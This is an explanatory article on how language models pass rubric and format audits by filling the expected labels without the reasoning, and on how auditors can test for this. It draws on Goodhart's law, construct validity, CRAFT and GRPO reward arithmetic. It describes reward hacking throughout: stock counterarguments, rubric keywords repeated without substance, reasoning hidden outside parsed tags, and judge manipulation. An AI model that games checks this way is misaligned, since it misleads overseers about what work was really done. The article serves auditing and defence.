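# How language models pass evaluation rubrics by supplying the expected labels without the reasoning, and how to test an audit for it

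## Structured checkers and the gap between a score and what it stands for

An output-format audit infers from the labels, fields or sections of an answer whether a language model did a required piece of reasoning. Auditors often treat a heading as a sign of reasoning because headings are easier to check than the reasoning itself. For example, if an answer about a drug has a section called "Contraindications", the audit counts this as evidence that the model checked for them. But a model can write that heading and a plausible sentence under it without checking anything. The result is a label-only answer, which has the required labels but not the reasoning they are meant to indicate.

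### Parsers, judges and reference answers

A structured checker is the program or model that applies the check and returns a score. The simplest is a parser, which searches the text for a fixed pattern, such as a line beginning with "Evidence:". *Standard Scorers*, part of the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's (UK AISI) evaluation framework, Inspect, describes several. One tests whether a target string appears anywhere in the output, and another extracts an answer with a regular expression (a formula that describes a pattern of characters) and compares it with the target. UK AISI also mentions scoring a model on whether it produced valid output in a given file format, and none of these checks requires understanding what the text means.

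A judge is a second language model that decides whether an answer meets a stated requirement. It commonly works from a rubric, a list of weighted requirements, each of which is a criterion. A rubric for medical advice might give three points for "tells the reader when to see a doctor", and the judge ticks that item or leaves it blank. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the total as a weighted sum:

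r(x, y) = w₁·s(c₁, x, y) + w₂·s(c₂, x, y) + … + w_K·s(c_K, x, y)

Here x is the question, y the answer, c₁ to c_K the criteria, w the weight of each criterion and s the judge's score on it.

An evaluator can also give the judge a reference answer and have it check whether the model's answer agrees. If the reference is "one half", a judge can accept "50%", which a plain string search would miss. Inspect supports judging with and without a reference, and UK AISI describes a variant that checks only whether the output includes a given fact. An evaluator can also take the majority verdict of several judging models.

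Developers use all of these checkers in training and in benchmarks, the fixed test sets on which they compare models. According to Shan and Shao, the technical reports for Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 suggest rubric-like criteria somewhere in the training or data pipeline. GLM-5's criteria for chat and role-play include instruction following, creativity and coherence. The companies document these practices only in part, so it is hard to say how much rubrics shaped a given model's behaviour. In an audit, a buyer, a regulator or an internal safety team uses the same tools to count how many of a deployed system's answers contain the sections that every answer should have.

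Structured checkers have spread largely because they are cheap. A parser can run over a million answers for almost nothing, and a judge is usually cheaper than a panel of experts, although Shan and Shao warn that writing a rubric for each question and paying for a judge's calls add expense and delay. Rubrics also appeal to developers because people can read the score item by item. A reward model trained on human preferences returns one number without a reason. With a rubric, a developer can see that an answer lost three points for never mentioning a doctor, and can change the weight of that item. But a tick beside "considers alternatives" is only as reliable as the check that produced it.

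### The four-field example

Suppose an auditor requires every answer to include a short form before its conclusion, with fields for Evidence, Assumptions, Counterargument and Confidence. The auditor asks whether the share of missed appointments fell at a clinic that began sending text reminders in May. Patients missed 120 of 800 appointments in April and 90 of 600 in May.

| Field | Reasoned answer | Label-only answer |
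|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 120 of 800 is 15%, and 90 of 600 is also 15%. | I reviewed all the relevant figures carefully. |
| Assumptions | The clinic counted late cancellations the same way in both months. | I assume that the data are reliable. |
| Counterargument | The number of missed appointments fell by a quarter, which looks like progress, but bookings fell by a quarter too. | Some might disagree, but the evidence supports this conclusion. |
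| Confidence | High for the share; low for whether the reminders had any effect. | High. |
| Answer | No, it stayed at 15%. | No, it did not fall. |

A parser that awards one point for each non-empty field gives both answers four out of four. A judge that compares only the final line with the reference answer "no" also passes both, and a guess on a yes-or-no question has an even chance of being right. A judge with the criterion "states a counterargument" might pass or fail the answer in the right-hand column, which has a sentence phrased like a counterargument.

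Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe this as compression. An evaluator maps many different behaviours onto one score, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument can receive the same score. The parser compresses severely, because it puts every answer with four non-empty fields in the same class, whatever the fields contain.

A false positive is an answer that passes a check it should fail, and the false positive rate is the share of answers deserving to fail that pass. If 100 of 1,000 answers are label-only and the parser passes 95 of those, its false positive rate is 95%, even though the mistaken passes make up only 9.5% of the batch. Parsers also make the opposite error, giving no credit to a well-reasoned answer written in plain paragraphs without headings. Under UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, Inspect's pattern-matching scorer marks an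 answer incorrect when the expected pattern is absent. That rule is sensible if the task is to follow the format, but misleading if the score is supposed to measure reasoning. Construct validity is how far a score measures the quality it is said to measure, and the same parser can have high construct validity for one claim and very little for another.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, the general name for this problem, comes from monetary policy. In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalls that the Bank of England, which he joined in 1968, asked him to find out whether the amount of money people held in Britain was predictable. Work that the Bank published in 1970 suggested that it was, finding quite a stable relationship between money, incomes and interest rates. The Bank used this finding as one argument for dropping direct controls on credit and relying on interest rates instead. The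 relationship broke down within a couple of years of being estimated, when broad money, which includes interest-bearing bank deposits, grew far faster in 1972 and 1973 than the equation predicted.

Critics blamed lax policy, but Goodhart attributes much of it to the change of regime, which encouraged banks to compete for deposits by paying more for them. The equation for narrow money held up, and when he looked at other developed countries, he noticed that the equation for the central bank's preferred measure almost always failed worst. He included this observation in what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives the original wording: a regularity in the data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

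The version of Goodhart's law most people know is later and broader than the original. Hoskin (1996), in *The 'awful idea of accountability'*, wrote that every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern drew on him in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), on the auditing of British universities, and gave the law its usual form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." One of her examples is that the more everyone expects students to get an upper second-class degree, the less the grade distinguishes one student from another. Similarly, in a format audit, four filled fields help distinguish between answers only while some answers lack them.

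Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which the relationship between a proxy and a goal can fail. In their model, a regulator cares about a goal G but can observe only a proxy M, and accepts whatever scores above some threshold. In the four-field example, the regulator is the auditor, G is the quality of the reasoning, M is the parser's count, and the threshold is four.

Regressional Goodhart is the mildest of them and, on their account, unavoidable. The proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for noise that happens to raise it. Suppose that 100 answers were written before anyone asked for the form, 50 of them reasoned and 50 not, and that 40 of the reasoned answers and 10 of the others happen to cover all four fields. Keeping only the answers that cover all four fields raises the share of reasoned answers from 50% to 80%, but the other 20% are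 still unreasoned. The same thing happens on a continuous scale. If quality and noise are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, an answer that scores two points above average is, on average, only one point better than average in quality.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches answers unlike any the designer saw. Suppose an auditor scores answers by how many assumptions they list, because careful answers listed four or five and careless ones listed one. Someone who generates a thousand drafts and keeps the highest-scoring one may get a list of sixty assumptions, most of them padding. *Embedded Agency* (2019) relates the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. It adds that the extremal case is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation increases.

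How bad this gets depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same model, in which the proxy equals the goal plus an error, and finds only a very weak effect when the errors are normally distributed. When the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, extreme errors are more likely than equally extreme values of the goal, and the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. Above some score, the higher-scoring of two answers is therefore probably the worse one. An auditor who knows only that the parser and experts agree on 90% of ordinary answers cannot tell which case applies.

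Causal Goodhart begins with an intervention by the regulator. In ordinary answers, a written counterargument usually exists because the writer came across one. Suppose the auditor now adds an instruction to every prompt to fill in all four fields. All 100 answers comply and pass, and the share of reasoned answers among the passes drops from 80% back to 50%. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation, since the intervention sets the proxy directly without changing the goal. The arithmetic assumes that the instruction doesn't affect the reasoning. It may, since a request for a counterargument can lead a model to produce a real one, but the pass rate can't show whether it did. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a parallel case with answer length. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a reward model can learn to score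 longer answers higher, and selecting on that score then yields longer answers that are no better.

Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own goals. If a vendor's contract depends on the pass rate, for example, the vendor can add a template that fills each field with a stock sentence. Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of response to an incentive a "cobra effect", after a possibly apocryphal story that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed them. The model itself might also be the second party. Gao, Schulman and Hilton thought the models in their 2022 experiments were too weak for adversarial strategies, but expected that this might change. Wang and colleagues now list judge manipulation and concealed errors among the typical patterns when a learned judge or a rubric supplies the score.

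*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* criticizes the scheme, objecting that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and that the original law was not about the regressional case. The second point seems historically right, since Goodhart's equation failed after policy changed and the banks responded. The distinctions are still useful to an auditor because different cases call for different responses. If the score is merely noisy, the auditor can keep using it but discount it. Once the prompt includes the form, earlier figures on how well headings predicted reasoning no longer apply.

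### Reward hacking without a hacker

Selection by score is most intense in reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, a reward signal scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This cycle repeats, often many thousands of times. The score may come from a model of human preferences, a judge, or a program such as a parser or a set of software tests.

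Reward hacking means raising the score a model is trained on without achieving what the score was meant to measure. Wang and colleagues describe it through the gap Δ(x, y) = r*(x, y) − r̃(x, y) between the true objective r*, which nobody observes directly, and the proxy reward r̃. Hacking occurs when training shifts probability towards outputs that do well on r̃ at the expense of r*. They also cite a stricter formal definition, which requires performance on the true objective to fall. A model that learns to fill in four fields while reasoning as poorly as before would not meet the stricter definition, but for an audit it is a clear case of reward hacking.

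Shan and Shao use the term "surface pattern matching" for the kind of rubric exploitation most relevant here, in which a model repeats the rubric's keywords ("I have ensured safety") without the underlying reasoning. They class over-optimisation of imperfect scores as an established finding, but present their account of how models exploit a rubric's wording as their own synthesis of the literature.

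Despite its name, hacking can happen without anyone trying to game the checker. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that the regressional and extremal effects need only selection pressure. A developer who tries ten prompts and keeps the one with the best pass rate applies that pressure, even though the model never changes and has no information about the parser.

Small advantages also compound over rounds of training. Suppose one answer in ten follows a stock template and always passes, while reasoned answers pass four times in five because they sometimes put the counterargument in the evidence field and leave its own field empty. A developer keeps the answers that pass, trains the next model to reproduce them in the same proportions, and repeats. Each round multiplies the ratio of template answers to reasoned ones by 1.25. About half of all answers follow the template after ten rounds, and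 about nine in ten after twenty, even though the developer wanted reasoning and the model was not trying to deceive anyone.

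## Deciding what a pass should prove

Before choosing a checker, an auditor should write down the claim that a pass has to support. "The answer passed the four-field check" could mean that a program found four headings, or that the model thought of an objection and let it influence the conclusion. These claims need different evidence, and a vendor who reports only that 97% of answers passed lets readers assume whichever meaning suits them. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) makes the same point about psychology, arguing that one does not validate a test "but only a principle for making inferences".

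### Five claims, from parsing to use

The table lists five claims an auditor might want to make, ordered roughly by how much evidence each one needs.

| Claim | Check that could support it | Still open after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| The output parses | A parser | Whether the fields contain anything |
| Each field is filled | A test for non-empty text, perhaps with a minimum length | Whether the text concerns the question |
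| The content is relevant | A judge or a person who reads the field beside the question | Whether the content is true |
| The content is correct or supported | Recalculation, comparison with sources or a reference answer, expert review | Whether the model relied on it |
| The content helped produce the answer | Experiments that change the reasoning and observe the answer | Whether the same holds for other questions |

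A parser can almost completely verify a claim that the output parses. Suppose the clinic's software reads the Confidence field and sends every answer marked "low" to a manager. The software needs a field with that name and a value it recognises, and a program can test for both. A pass is also strong evidence that each field is filled, although "N/A" counts as text. A minimum length would reject "N/A", but it would accept "I reviewed all the relevant figures carefully."

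Checking relevance requires a person or a model to read the text. The stock counterargument in the label-only answer ("Some might disagree, but the evidence supports this conclusion") would fit almost any question, whereas the remark that bookings also fell by a quarter is specific to this clinic. A judge can often tell the difference. But a model could also have written that bookings fell by half, which would be false but just as relevant.

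How an auditor checks correctness depends on the field. The auditor can confirm with a calculator that 120 of 800 is 15%, but has to call the clinic to check the assumption that it counted late cancellations the same way in both months. A single "High" under Confidence can't be checked, so the auditor has to collect many answers and see how often the ones marked "High" are right.

Even a correct calculation may not have influenced the answer. The model could have reached "no" first and produced the arithmetic afterwards, and the text would look the same either way. An auditor can test for this by editing the reasoning text, for example by changing a figure, and checking whether the conclusion changes.

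Proving one of the five claims doesn't always prove the weaker ones. For example, a model can rely heavily on a false assumption, so that the assumption helps produce the answer but isn't correct. An auditor who needs several of the claims therefore has to test each one. A format check alone can support only the two weakest claims, and anyone who infers more from a pass is assuming that the headings in the audited answers are accompanied by reasoning.

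### Construct validity

Whether that assumption holds is a question of construct validity. Cronbach and Meehl wrote about construct validity after a committee of the American Psychological Association had spent four years deciding what developers should investigate before publishing a test. The committee distinguished four kinds of validity. For predictive validity, an investigator compares scores with an outcome measured later, and for concurrent validity, with one measured at the same time. For content validity, the investigator shows that the questions fairly sample the subject. Construct validity is for qualities such as anxiety, which no single outcome or set of questions adequately defines.

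In one of their examples, scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. A researcher who only wants to predict sweating can use that correlation without further justification. But a researcher who concludes that the test measures proneness to anxiety has to address rival explanations, such as academic ambition. High correlations with friends' ratings of tenseness and with an established anxiety scale support the anxiety explanation, while negligible correlations with social class and vocational aims count against ambition.

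An auditor can treat the four-field score the same way. If it measures reasoning, it should rise with experts' ratings of the arguments and separate models that experts consider careful from those they consider careless. It shouldn't rise just because the answers are longer. Cronbach and Meehl also show how to roughly bound the irrelevant part of a score. If a supposed test of creativity correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, and creativity by definition excludes such knowledge, then at least 16% of the test's reliable variance (0.40 squared) is irrelevant. If the four-field score correlated 0.70 with answer length, about half of its variance would be suspect, though not necessarily irrelevant, because length is usually at least slightly related to quality.

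*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) treats validity as a property of what scores mean and of the actions people base on them. It describes two main threats. Construct underrepresentation occurs when a test is too narrow, as a four-field form would be if good answers in some domain also required a check of units or dates. Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when something other than the intended quality changes the score, in either direction. Messick calls it construct-irrelevant easiness when clues in a task's format let people respond correctly in ways that are unrelated to the quality being tested. Label-only answers fit this description closely, since a prompt that names the four fields also reveals what the parser checks for. Construct-irrelevant difficulty lowers the score instead, for example when a model reasons well but omits a closing tag.

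Messick admits that people often disagree about which part of a score is irrelevant. Skill at communicating mathematical ideas may be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of what he calls the higher-order construct of mathematical power. An auditor similarly has to decide whether filling in a form correctly should count. Putting the counterargument in the right field is part of a good answer if a doctor has to find it within seconds, but is irrelevant if the auditor wants to know only whether the model considered an objection.

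The measurement theorist Michael Kane made the procedure more explicit. As *A contemporary approach to validity arguments* summarises it, an evaluator first states the claims and assumptions behind a proposed decision, then tests those assumptions, and finally organises the evidence into an argument. Kane divides the argument into four inferences. Suppose an auditor finds that 190 of 200 sampled answers pass the four-field check:

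- **Scoring** goes from the text of each answer to its score, and fails if the parser misreads a heading.
- **Generalisation** goes from these 200 answers to the model's performance across the whole test setting, and fails if the auditor happened to sample easy questions.
- **Extrapolation** goes from the test to real use, and fails if managers at the clinic ask vaguer questions than the auditor did.
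- **Implications** go from the score to a decision, such as letting staff act on the answers without review.

Doubling the sample to 400 gives an auditor a more precise estimate of the pass rate, but it doesn't help the auditor tell whether a filled Counterargument field reflects an objection that the model considered.

### The same question for benchmarks

Developers of language-model benchmarks often don't write this argument down. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmark articles from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles presented evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most articles (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers considered nearly half of those definitions contested. These percentages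 are approximate, because when a second reviewer coded 46 of the articles, chance-corrected agreement averaged 0.524, where 1 is perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

Bean and colleagues identify format as a confounder because a model can know the answer but fail to format it correctly. In 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed, models had to respond in a structured format such as JSON. They recommend testing the formatting skill separately, allowing retries, and validating whatever program or model extracts the answer. For the four-field form, the auditor could ask the model to copy given sentences into the four fields. If the model fails this task, it has a formatting problem, and its failures on the real questions are weak evidence about its reasoning. If it always succeeds, it can fill in the form, so its passes on the real questions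 need further explanation before they count as evidence of reasoning.

Bean and colleagues also suggest defining a contested quality partly by what it excludes, as in "repeating memorised answers is not reasoning". An auditor could write that restating the conclusion is not a counterargument, which gives a judge something definite to reject. Their worked example is GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. They consider it generally valid as a measure of performance on such problems, but want more clarity when people use the same scores as evidence of general logical reasoning.

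*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) puts this into statistical form. Several benchmarks that supposedly measure mathematical reasoning should give scores that move together (convergent validity), and the pattern of correlations should also separate that ability from others (discriminant validity). The simplest way to express this is a latent factor model, whose usual form is

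xⱼ = λⱼ·f + eⱼ

where xⱼ is a model's score on benchmark j, f is the ability that nobody observes directly, λⱼ is how strongly the score depends on it, and eⱼ is everything else that affects the score. In a format audit, the scores might be the parser's count, a judge's rating and an expert's rating, collected for a number of models. If the parser's count follows obedience to unrelated formatting requests more closely than it follows the experts' ratings, the auditor should treat it mainly as a measure of obedience. Correlation across models needs care here, since stronger models tend to be better at both.

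### How training can empty a pass of information

Validity can also change after an auditor has established it. Cronbach and Meehl cite the psychologist Harold Gulliksen's point that a test remains a reasonable measure of intellectual functioning if coaching improves both a pupil's test scores and schoolwork, but has poor validity if coaching improves only the scores. Training a model against a structured checker is a form of coaching, so it can change the checker's validity too.

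Suppose that half of a model's answers contain the required reasoning. All four labels appear in 95% of those answers and in 10% of the others, and the parser passes an answer when it finds all four. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a passing answer contains the reasoning is

P(reasoning | pass) = (0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0.5) = 0.475 / 0.525 ≈ 0.90

A pass therefore raises the probability from 50% to about 90%, so the parser is quite useful. The developer then trains the model to produce the labels, which then appear in 99% of both kinds of answer. The table gives the counts for 1,000 answers.

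| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoned answers that pass | 475 of 500 | 495 of 500 |
| Unreasoned answers that pass | 50 of 500 | 495 of 500 |
| Pass rate | 52.5% | 99% |
| Share of passes with reasoning | 90.5% | 50% |
| Share of failures with reasoning | 5.3% | 50% |

The pass rate has nearly doubled, but a pass no longer gives any information about reasoning. A pass multiplies the odds that a response contains the reasoning by the ratio of the labelling rate with reasoning to the rate without it. Before training, that ratio was 0.95/0.10, or 9.5. It is now 0.99/0.99, or 1, so a pass leaves the odds unchanged. A failure also gives no information now, although before training a missing label was a strong sign that the reasoning was missing too.

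How strongly a pass indicates reasoning also depends on how common reasoning was before training. If only one answer in five had contained reasoning then, a pass with the same parser would have raised the probability that an answer contained it to about 70%.

As with the instruction to fill in all four fields, the auditor can't tell from the pass rate whether the reasoning also improved. If 99% of both reasoned and unreasoned answers contained the expected labels, the pass rate would stay at 99% even if the share of reasoned answers rose from 50% to 90%. To find out, the auditor needs a sample of the current model's answers that someone has checked for reasoning by a method other than the rubric, and must use it to re-estimate how often unreasoned answers pass.

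### CRAFT, a form with checks across its fields

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?*, trained models to fill in a structured form and measured format, accuracy and reasoning separately. Their method, CRAFT, is for questions that require a model to combine facts from several retrieved documents, with distracting documents mixed in. In the full template, the model fills in four tagged fields: a plan that divides the question into parts, a list of the documents it will use, its reasoning, and its answer.

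Four rewards, each between 0 and 1 and equally weighted, make up the training score:

R = R_format + R_citation + R_answer + R_judge

The format reward is 1 if all the required tags appear in the right order and 0 otherwise, regardless of the text between them. An answer that scores 0 on format also gets 0 for citations and correctness. The citation reward is 1 if the listed documents are exactly the ones the benchmark marks as necessary, 0.5 if the two lists overlap only partly, and 0 if they don't overlap. The answer reward is 1 if the answer exactly matches an accepted one, ignoring differences such as capitalization and punctuation.

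A larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, acts as the training judge and averages four yes-or-no checks:

- The reasoning follows the plan.
- The reasoning cites at least one document, and none outside the declared list.
- The answer follows from the reasoning.
- The cited documents support the claims in the reasoning.

After training, the same judge gives each answer one overall verdict, and Liu and colleagues call the share that passes "faithfulness". They use the word to mean that the text is internally consistent and that the documents support it. They explicitly do not claim that the text recovers the computation behind the answer, so even a perfect score would not show whether the written reasoning helped produce the answer.

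Researchers trained four sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, on 20,000 questions. On a shorter template with only reasoning and answer fields, the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, went from 1.03% to 99.50% format compliance, but its exact-match accuracy was 0.00% on all three test sets. Its answers shared hardly any words with the accepted ones, so strict matching doesn't explain the zero. A parser that looked only for the tags would have passed nearly all of the model's outputs.

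The judge did little better, passing between 85% and 92% of this model's answers on the three test sets. Without a plan or a document list to compare, it could make only two of its four checks: whether the answer follows from the reasoning, and whether the documents support the claims. A model that accurately quotes a distracting document and draws a conclusion from it could pass both checks and still be wrong. The model was able to learn the task, since it reached between 23.87% and 36.70% exact match when Liu and colleagues trained it to give only an answer. Requiring a reasoning field therefore greatly reduced accuracy for a model this small.

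The 7-billion-parameter model did much better. On the full template, training raised its accuracy and judged faithfulness on every test set.

| Test set | Exact match, before and after | Judged faithfulness, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 35.83% → 53.13% | 58.47% → 83.87% |
| HotpotQA | 56.47% → 64.06% | 83.30% → 96.31% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 57.87% → 78.23% | 76.92% → 96.79% |

Format compliance on MuSiQue rose only from 90.90% to 97.70% over the same training. The model was already using the tags, and the improvement was in what it wrote between them. Format compliance is therefore a poor measure of how well a model answers these questions. It rose from almost zero to almost 100% in one model that gave no correct answers, and barely changed in the other while accuracy rose by 17 points.

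Most of the larger model's improvement in this setting came from rewards that a program can compute from known answers and known supporting documents. When Liu and colleagues removed the judge's reward and kept the others, the model still reached 51.53% exact match and 81.96% faithfulness on MuSiQue. Adding the judge improved the scores in all twelve comparisons they made, but by about two points each time. Few auditors of deployed systems have known answers or supporting documents to compute such rewards from.

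The faithfulness scores also deserve some caution, because the same judge supplied the reward and the final verdict. Liu and colleagues compared the judge with two human annotators on 500 MuSiQue answers and found 93.0% agreement, averaged over the four checks. However, most of these answers were good, which makes high agreement easier to reach. By their counts, the annotators recorded 394 failures across the four checks and the judge passed 82 of them, a false positive rate of about 21%. The rate was highest, at 29%, on the check that the reasoning uses only the declared documents. A short program can do this check without error when the reasoning cites documents by number.

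### The case for asking for fields

That last check is possible only because the template makes the model list the documents it uses, which is the best argument for structured output. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the model must identify the creator of a work, the creator's nationality, and the average income in that country. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model gives the correct answer, $59,039. But it confuses the American producer Aaron Spelling with someone else, concludes that the creator is English, and still uses the American income figure, which it takes from a document it didn't list. Someone who saw only the answer would mark it right. With the fields separated, the judge failed it on all four checks, and a program could have flagged the unlisted document without the judge.

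Filling in a form can also improve the model's answers. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 78.23% exact match when Liu and colleagues trained it on the full template and 60.34% when they trained it to give only the answer. On MuSiQue, the gap was about three points. This is some evidence that the intermediate text contributes to the answer, but a comparison of averages can't show that it did in any particular case.

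More fields also give a checker more chances to find a fault, so pass rates from different templates aren't comparable. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 58.47% for faithfulness on MuSiQue with the full template and 76.53% with one that had only reasoning and answer fields. Liu and colleagues attribute the higher figure to the judge having fewer relations to assess. A vendor could raise a pass rate the same way, by deleting the field that fails most often.

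An auditor can draw a conclusion from an empty field without reading anything, which isn't possible with a filled one. An empty Counterargument field means the model hasn't stated an objection where the reader will look for one. When a doctor or clinic manager needs to see that objection, its absence is a defect, whatever the model computed. A missing field is weaker evidence about the quality of the answer. On a template with a plan, reasoning and an answer, Liu and colleagues' trained 3-billion-parameter model produced the correct format for only 9.60% of HotpotQA questions, yet 53.13% of its answers were exactly right. The judge passed just 7.29% of them.

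## How a model learns to supply the labels alone

Liu and colleagues' smallest model produced nearly perfect tags and no correct answers. A model can come to do this by imitating examples that contain the labels, following a prompt that names them, or earning reward for them in training. Developers often use examples, prompts and rewards together on the same model, so an auditor usually can't tell from label-only answers what caused them.

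### Imitating formatted examples

In supervised fine-tuning, a developer collects example answers and adjusts the model to make them more probable, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For a question x and an example answer with tokens y₁ to y_T, training lowers the loss

L = −[log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log π(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)]

where π is the probability the model gives to each token.

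Suppose the examples are 5,000 answers in the four-field form. The heading "Counterargument:" appears in the same place in all of them, so the model soon predicts it almost perfectly. The sentence below it is different every time. To predict that bookings also fell by a quarter, the model has to compare two numbers in the question. If it can't, it can still lower its loss without considering an objection, by raising the probability of whatever usually follows that heading, such as "Some might disagree".

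Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, used imitation to teach models to write out their thinking before answering. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answer about 6,000 prompts. Gemini's own reasoning wasn't accessible, so they told it to write a simulated thinking trace before each answer. The smaller models therefore learned what thinking looks like from text written to simulate it. Imitating the traces still helped. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 31.2 over seven benchmarks after imitating answers with traces, and 28.3 after imitating the same answers without them.

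Imitating correct examples doesn't guarantee correct content either. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on 11,700 logic puzzles whose written justifications had all passed a checking program. The program still rejected 23% of the model's justifications for its answers to new puzzles.

### Reading the rubric from the prompt

A model may need no training on a form if the prompt names its fields. For example, an instruction to include a counterargument makes a "Counterargument" heading likely. Bhaskar and colleagues also tried prompting two base models (models trained only to predict text) with a fixed instruction to write a thinking section before each answer. Before any further training, both models scored lower with the instruction than without it (1.4 against 3.4 for Llama, and 10.6 against 11.9 for Qwen).

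In a medical example from *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (Tarek and Beheshti, 2025), the instructions asked for reasoning inside one pair of tags and a multiple-choice answer inside another. On a question about a man with itchy, watery eyes, a model wrote in its reasoning section only that ketotifen eye drops were the most appropriate treatment, and then chose that option. In another response, the model reasoned step by step outside the tags, where a parser wouldn't look. These examples don't isolate the effect of the prompt, because the training also rewarded correct answers in the required format.

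A model might also infer criteria that nobody has stated. A request for a "balanced" answer, for example, suggests that someone will look for an objection. This is a conjecture, but an auditor can allow for the possibility by assuming that a model could infer any criterion that a careful reader could infer from the prompt.

### Reward for the format: a group of eight

Many recent experiments on reward use group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares a model's answers with one another. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe one round of it in four steps:

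1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt.
2. The checker gives each answer a reward.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. The algorithm makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to its size.

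In symbols, the advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s

where rᵢ is its reward, r̄ the group's mean and s its standard deviation.

Suppose a model writes eight answers to the question about missed appointments, and each credited field is worth 0.25. Six answers contain real reasoning, but they discuss the assumptions and the counterargument under Evidence, so the parser credits only Evidence and Confidence. The other two are label-only answers that put stock sentences under three headings and omit Confidence.

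| Answers | Fields credited | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six reasoned | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | −0.58 |
| Two label-only | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | +1.73 |

The mean reward is (6 × 0.50 + 2 × 0.75) / 8 = 0.5625, and the standard deviation is about 0.108. A reasoned answer is 0.0625 below the mean, so its advantage is −0.0625 / 0.108 ≈ −0.58. A label-only answer is 0.1875 above the mean, so its advantage is about +1.73. The update makes the two label-only answers more probable and the six reasoned ones less probable. Because the advantage applies to the whole answer, training discourages the reasoned answers' correct arithmetic as well as their misplaced counterarguments.

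Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the rewards. If each field were worth 0.01 instead of 0.25, the advantages would be the same. Giving format a small weight therefore doesn't reduce its effect on training in a group where the answers differ only in format. Once all eight answers are label-only and earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, so this prompt no longer moves the model towards stock sentences or back towards reasoning.

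### When gaming pays

Let q be the average share of the form's fields that earn credit in a label-only answer, and h the average share that earn credit in an answer that attempts the reasoning. If every field carries equal weight, label-only answers score higher on average when q is greater than h. In the group of eight, q is 0.75 (three fields of four) and h is 0.50 (two of four). The value of h depends on both the model and the checker, because an honest attempt can fail when the model reasons poorly or when the checker doesn't give credit for good reasoning.

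Rad and colleagues derive a similar condition for whole answers that either pass or fail. They define J as the rate at which good answers pass minus the rate at which bad ones pass. In their simplified model of GRPO, the share m of bad answers changes over time as

dm/dt = −η · (J / σ) · m²(1 − m)²

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the reward. When J is positive, bad answers die out, and random checking errors only slow this down. When J is negative, bad answers take over. They added artificial errors to the reward while training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python, and its accuracy rose or fell depending on the sign of J, as predicted. For the parser in the earlier Bayes example, J falls from 0.85 to zero once the model has learned to produce the labels, and the parser's reward then no longer favours reasoning.

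The equation assumes that every bad answer has the same chance of passing, which is rarely true of real checkers. A judge might pass 80% of reasoned answers and only 10% of unreasoned ones, giving a J of 0.70. But if one rare unreasoned template always passes, the model earns a higher expected reward by using it than by reasoning. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on checker errors, concludes that the harm depends less on how often a checker is wrong than on whether the model can find the error and repeat it.

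The experiments broadly fit that conclusion. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports results for a checker that made errors at random. The best average score on unit tests (small programs that check code) was 0.892 when the checker's rates of wrong passes and wrong failures were both 5%, 0.869 when both were 30%, and 0.781 when both were 50%, which makes its verdicts random. These figures come almost entirely from single runs. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026), by contrast, GRPO raised a checker's acceptance rate from 69.5% to 99.4% while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five repetitions showed the same pattern, though each used only 320 sampled answers. More than half of the accepted answers were already wrong at the start, so training had many accepted errors to reinforce.

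### The economics of effort

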